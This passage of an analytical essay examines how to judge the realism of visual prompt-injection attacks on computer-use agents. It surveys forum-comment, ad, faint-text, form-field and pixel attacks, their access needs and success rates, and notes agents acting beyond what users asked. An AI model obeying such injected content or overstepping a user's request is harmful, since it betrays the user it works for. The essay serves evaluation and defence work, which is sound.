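An evaluator who used only the fixed comment would conclude that Gemini 3.5 Flash was safe from this kind of attack. But the gap between the top and bottom rows overstates the benefit of better wording, because the fixed comment got only one attempt. Xiong and colleagues reply that another attempt would only repeat the same text, but agents behave somewhat randomly and might obey on a second reading.

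It is fairer to compare the lower two rows, which have the same number of attempts. There, the lessons account for a rise of 14 to 20 percentage points. Another fairer comparison uses 50 new cases, with one comment for each and no further feedback. In these cases, the lessons raised the success rate from 12 to 20 per cent against Opus 4.8 and from 6 to 26 per cent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of these rates are imprecise because there are so few cases. For example, the 24 per cent against Opus 4.8 is 12 successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent.

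The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need feedback. In the experiment, the attacker saw the agent's screens and actions, any reasoning it returned, and whether the attack had worked. Somebody who posts a comment and waits would see none of this. But that person could practise on their own copy of an agent, and two lessons learned from Opus 4.6 also helped against the other two models. Xiong and colleagues put the cost at roughly 150 to 250 dollars per round of feedback for the Claude models.

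Xiong and colleagues call the comments "stealthy", but the text is readable on the page. Their project page defines one technique, "visual blending", as matching the tone and formatting of the surrounding posts. They also treat an attack as stealthier if it leaves the user's task intact, and agents completed that task in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. Neither property stops a person from seeing the comment. The comments may well be plausible, since they read like ordinary advice, but the study didn't show them to people. Its success labels also don't record whether the agent warned the user.

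### What each rule leaves in

Without a stealth requirement, every attack in the table below counts as realistic. The two right-hand columns show whether each attack still counts under the stricter rules, where there is enough evidence to decide.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Inconspicuous or plausible? | Imperceptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comment, message or shared file (Liao and colleagues) | An account on the site | Doubtful, because it opens with an urgent appeal | No |
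| Adapted forum comment (Xiong and colleagues) | An account, and an agent to practise on | Probably plausible, but untested | No |
| Advertisement (*AdInject*) | An advertising account | Possibly plausible, but untested | No |
| Emails, chat messages and pop-up ads (Cao and colleagues) | An account or email address, or an ad slot | Untested | No |
| Pop-ups that mention the user's request | Control of part of the screen, and knowledge of the request | Doubtful | No |
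| Faint text on a web page (Brave) | A web page | Probably, but untested | Untested |
| Textured picture that reveals text when shrunk | An uploaded image | Untested | Untested |
| Faint text inside a phone app | An app that the user installs | Yes, in small tests | No |
| Text displayed for one step (*Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents*) | An app that the user installs | Probably | No |
| Text added to a saved screenshot | A malicious app with access to storage | Yes | Yes, for someone watching the phone |
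| Transparent form field | Control of the page's code | Yes | Usually, though it can leave an odd gap |
| Noise across a whole page (WebInject) | Control of the page's code, and model weights | Disputed | Disputed |
| Altered picture in one region (*MIRAGE*) | One image on the page, and model weights | Probably | Untested on its own |
| Altered wallpaper, post or project page | An image in the right place, and model weights | Untested | Untested |

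If an evaluator counts only imperceptible content, the first five rows are excluded, four of which describe attacks that require only an account, an email address or an advertising budget. The only attacks that clearly still count are text added to a saved screenshot and the transparent form field, and these need a malicious app or control of a website's code. Several attacks that need model weights also count if the evaluator accepts their designers' claims about visibility. The attacks most likely to qualify while needing little access are Brave's faint text and the textured picture, but neither has been tested with people yet.

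Requiring attacks to be invisible to a watching user gives an odd picture of the threat. An agent could pass tests involving dishonest web developers and phone malware without ever being tested on a misleading forum comment. Some of the attackers still included, such as anyone who controls a page's code, could also do harm without an agent.

Liao and colleagues define realism differently in *RedTeamCUA*, allowing only text that an outsider could post. By this standard, the transparent form field is unrealistic even though nobody can see it. *AdInject* also objects to attacks that need access an outsider lacks, but it counts advertisements as something an outsider can place. The two ideas of realism answer separate questions, and an evaluator needs to know both whether the attacker can deliver the content and whether a person would let it work.

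### When a visible attack does more harm

Suppose a visible attack succeeds at rate V when nobody interferes, and a hidden one at rate H. Users watch with probability w, and a watching user stops the visible attack with probability d. If watchers never stop the hidden attack, the visible one does more harm when

V(1 − wd) > H.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let V be 0.50 and H be 0.20. The two attacks do equal harm when wd = 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60, and the hidden attack is worse only above that point. If users watch half of all sessions and stop 40 per cent of the visible attacks they watch, wd is 0.20. The visible attack still succeeds in 40 per cent of cases, twice as often as the hidden one.

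The visible attack's success rate under other assumptions is as follows:

| | Watchers stop 40% | Watchers stop 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Users watch 10% of sessions | 48% | 46% |
| Users watch 50% of sessions | 40% | 30% |
| Users watch 90% of sessions | 32% | 14% |

The hidden attack's rate of 20 per cent exceeds the visible attack's rate only in the bottom right-hand cell. If users watch fewer than 60 per cent of sessions, the hidden attack can't do more harm with these figures, even if every watcher catches every visible attack. In a scheduled cloud run, w is zero, so the attack with the higher raw success rate always does more harm.

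The break-even point falls as the gap between V and H narrows. If hiding the text reduces the attack's success by only a tenth, as it might with faint text and a capable model, the break-even point is 0.10.

The formula leaves out at least three things. One is that a watching user may catch a hidden attack by its effects, such as an unexpected upload. If this happens with probability b, the hidden attack's rate becomes H(1 − wb). In the bottom right-hand cell, a b of 0.5 lowers it from 20 to 11 per cent, which is less than the visible attack's 14 per cent. (The 80 per cent already includes visible attacks that users catch by their effects.)

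Delivery could matter more than any of these probabilities, because both rates are per encounter and the total harm also depends on how many agents encounter the attack. Suppose a site removes the visible notice after 100 agents have read it, while the hidden one stays up until 1,000 have. At success rates of 40 and 20 per cent, the visible notice harms 40 users and the hidden one 200. But far more people can post a comment than can edit a site's code, which increases the total harm from visible attacks. Neither effect has been measured.

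Attacks also differ in how much harm they do, yet an unwanted breakfast order and a leaked tax return each count as one success. Developers in one survey said they paid more attention to risky tasks. If other users do the same, w is highest where an attack would do the most harm, and a single average for w would overstate the danger in those sessions and understate it elsewhere. It makes more sense to do the calculation separately for a bank page, a background tab and an overnight run.

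### Arguments for requiring stealth

The best argument for concentrating on imperceptible attacks is that the model has to defend itself against them unaided. A user, a moderator or another visitor might catch a red banner, but not invisible text. If testing is expensive, evaluators should spend their money on the attacks that only the model can catch. This is persuasive for a session with an attentive user. In an overnight run, though, the user won't catch the banner either, so the argument supports testing the banner as well.

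*MIRAGE* instead excludes attacks because of the website they would appear on. A conspicuous overlay would violate its threat model, and it claims that text attacks are impractical on a trusted site. The overlay could be unrealistic even if no user ever looks at the screen, because the site might reject it before publishing it.

But moderators can inspect a submission at leisure, enlarge it and run software on it, so they may find faint text that users would miss. They may still see nothing wrong with a forum comment that reads like troubleshooting advice. If an evaluator excludes an attack because a moderator would remove it, the threat model should name the moderator, and the visibility test should use what moderators see. *MIRAGE* tested its pictures on people comparing screenshots, and *AdInject* did not test moderation, so neither shows how much a real site would let through.

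Data from the live web seem to support requiring stealth. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. About 70 per cent were in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments and the headers a server sends with a page. If real attackers hide their instructions, the attacks used in tests should arguably be hidden too.

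There are several problems with that inference:

- Text in a header never reaches a screenshot, so it says little about visual prompt injection.
- Site operators had placed 78 per cent of the injections themselves, often to deter AI crawlers or detect bots. Only 1.4 per cent came from users' posts and comments.
- The search looked for known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. It would miss most plausible text, including comments like those in *SIR*.
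- Some of the "hidden" text was probably visible. The study counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below the accessibility minimum of 4.5 to 1, though many people can read fainter text. This check flagged about 2,400 injections, more than any other test of displayed text.

The injections were also weak, with models complying at most 8 per cent of the time in the study's own trials. The injections people currently put on websites are useful evidence about common practice but a poor guide to what a determined attacker would do to a computer-use agent.

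### Arguments for accepting plausible content

Treating inconspicuous and plausible content as a realistic attack fits what is known about users. People agree to privacy policies they haven't read and let manipulative designs through while supervising an agent, so an attack in readable text can get past them.

Attackers may rely more on plausible content as models learn to resist obvious orders. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, expect a shift towards false claims that, if true, would justify the action the attacker wants. For example, a hotel page might state that the guest's employer has already approved the breakfast package. That claim could change what the agent does without telling it to disregard its user.

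Researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed an authority that the user hadn't given the assistant, and in the other it was neutral. Two programs designed to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard by design, because the programs saw only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had authorised. Any filter that looks at a page without knowing the user's wishes has the same limitation. In a separate test, an automated attacker that adjusted such claims succeeded against an email assistant 96.7 per cent of the time, while fixed attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

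One objection is that applying this rule requires testing dozens of people on each page. Many evaluators can't afford this for hundreds of cases. They could test a sample from each family of attacks and label the rest as untested, which is less satisfying but better than guessing.

Plausible attacks resemble honest content. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that if an agent can't check a claim, it must either reject some true claims or accept some false ones. An agent that ignored everything on a hotel page would pass every test of this kind but be useless for booking hotels. So the evaluator also has to measure how often the agent acts correctly on honest versions of the same text.

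### Arguments for requiring no stealth

Dropping the stealth requirement takes little effort, avoids disputes about what people can see, and covers sessions that nobody watches. The resulting success rates include attacks that a user or a website would have stopped, so the usual objection is that they exaggerate the danger. People could misread the figures that way, but an evaluator can deal with this by reporting the rate without a watcher and then adjusting it. If the evaluator never runs the visible attacks, nobody can adjust for a different assumption later.

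A more serious problem, suggested by the results from *SIR*, is that without a stealth requirement, evaluators may settle for crude, blatant text because it is easiest to write. Developers can train models to reject that text, and scores will improve while agents remain vulnerable to better wording. The fixed comment that failed completely against Gemini 3.5 Flash came from a benchmark with realistic limits on access. Visible attacks are therefore worth testing only if someone keeps trying to improve them.

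### Whether resisting visible attacks protects against hidden ones

Some evaluators might hope to avoid the question by testing only visible attacks. They could argue that an agent that ignores an instruction in large black letters should also ignore the same instruction in faint grey ones, which are harder to read, so visible attacks are the hardest test and hidden ones add nothing.

When an attack uses readable text, results from a visible version often apply to a hidden one, provided that the wording, the model and the rest of the product stay the same. Even then, they may not apply if a safety classifier recognises bold text but misses faint text, or if the hidden text reaches the agent through the page's code, a route the visible test did not cover.

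The reasoning doesn't extend to pixel attacks. An altered picture needn't contain an instruction that the agent could recognise and refuse, so being good at ignoring strangers' instructions may not protect a model from it. In the *MIRAGE* tests, attacks with readable text, including a pop-up, redirected the agent running on LLaVA at most 29 per cent of the time, while the altered picture did so 96 per cent. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on a test set without pixel attacks and still be vulnerable to them.

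Detectors that catch visible attacks can similarly miss imperceptible ones. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that look for prompt injection in text and images aimed at web agents. Some caught explicit instructions and visible image changes with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on imperceptible changes and on attacks without explicit instructions. The study didn't test how agents respond to these attacks.

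Resistance may not even carry over from one kind of readable text to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 and SecAlign, a version with extra training against prompt injection. Neither sent an email in response to any of 4,300 injections written by people. But when the user had asked only for a summary, and an email falsely claimed that the assistant could reply, Llama replied 54 per cent of the time and SecAlign 88 per cent. The false claim made little difference, since the rates for neutral emails were 50 and 85 per cent. The problem was mainly that the models did more than the user had asked, which the 4,300 injections had not revealed.

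Resistance to pixel attacks also doesn't show that a model will resist other attacks. A closed model may resist every pixel attack in a test because the attackers lacked its weights, and still follow malicious instructions in a forum comment.

### Reporting results so that readers can apply their own rule

An evaluator doesn't have to choose one rule for everybody. A report can give enough detail for a bank and a company running agents overnight to draw different conclusions from the same tests:

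1. **State the observer assumption.** The report should say who might be watching, what they see and when they can intervene. If the person is a moderator or another visitor, it should say so.
2. **Give a separate result for each grade of stealth.** The headings are visible, plausible, inconspicuous and imperceptible. Each claim about what people see needs either a test with people or the label "untested".
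3. **List the attacker's access separately.** This includes where the attacker can put content, whether they have the model's weights, what they know about the user's request, and how much feedback and how many attempts they get.
4. **Define success.** An agent that clicks an ad has not necessarily caused any damage. The report should also say whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it warned the user.
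5. **Run matched pages.** A visible version of each hidden attack shows what hiding costs, and a harmless version shows whether the agent or detector is reacting to the attack at all. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) pairs attacks, most of them observed in real use, with control pages for this reason, and tests several views of each page.
6. **Adjust for watching last.** The report should first give the success rate with nobody interfering, then show how it changes over a range of values for w and d.

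Applied to the two attacks described earlier, the main entries would look like this:

| | Forum comment (Xiong and colleagues), Claude Opus 4.8 | Pop-up ad (*AdInject*), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Not specified | Nobody supervising |
| Grade of stealth | Visible, plausibility untested | Visible, plausibility untested |
| Access | Forum account and feedback from earlier runs | Advertising account, with moderation untested |
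| Attempts | Up to 10 per case | One ad per run |
| Success means | Harm done and the user's task completed | The agent clicked the ad |
| Success rate | 24% | 94% |

The rows above the bottom one show that its two percentages measure different things, so the fourfold gap between them doesn't mean the advertisement was four times as dangerous.

Averaging results across grades would hide even more. Suppose a test set has 100 forum comments and 20 altered pictures. One agent obeys 10 comments and is fooled by 16 pictures, while another obeys 24 comments and is fooled by 2 pictures. Both have a pooled attack success rate of 22 per cent. A company whose agents use a closed model and read public forums should prefer the first agent, while one whose model has public weights and whose agents mostly look at uploaded photos should prefer the second.
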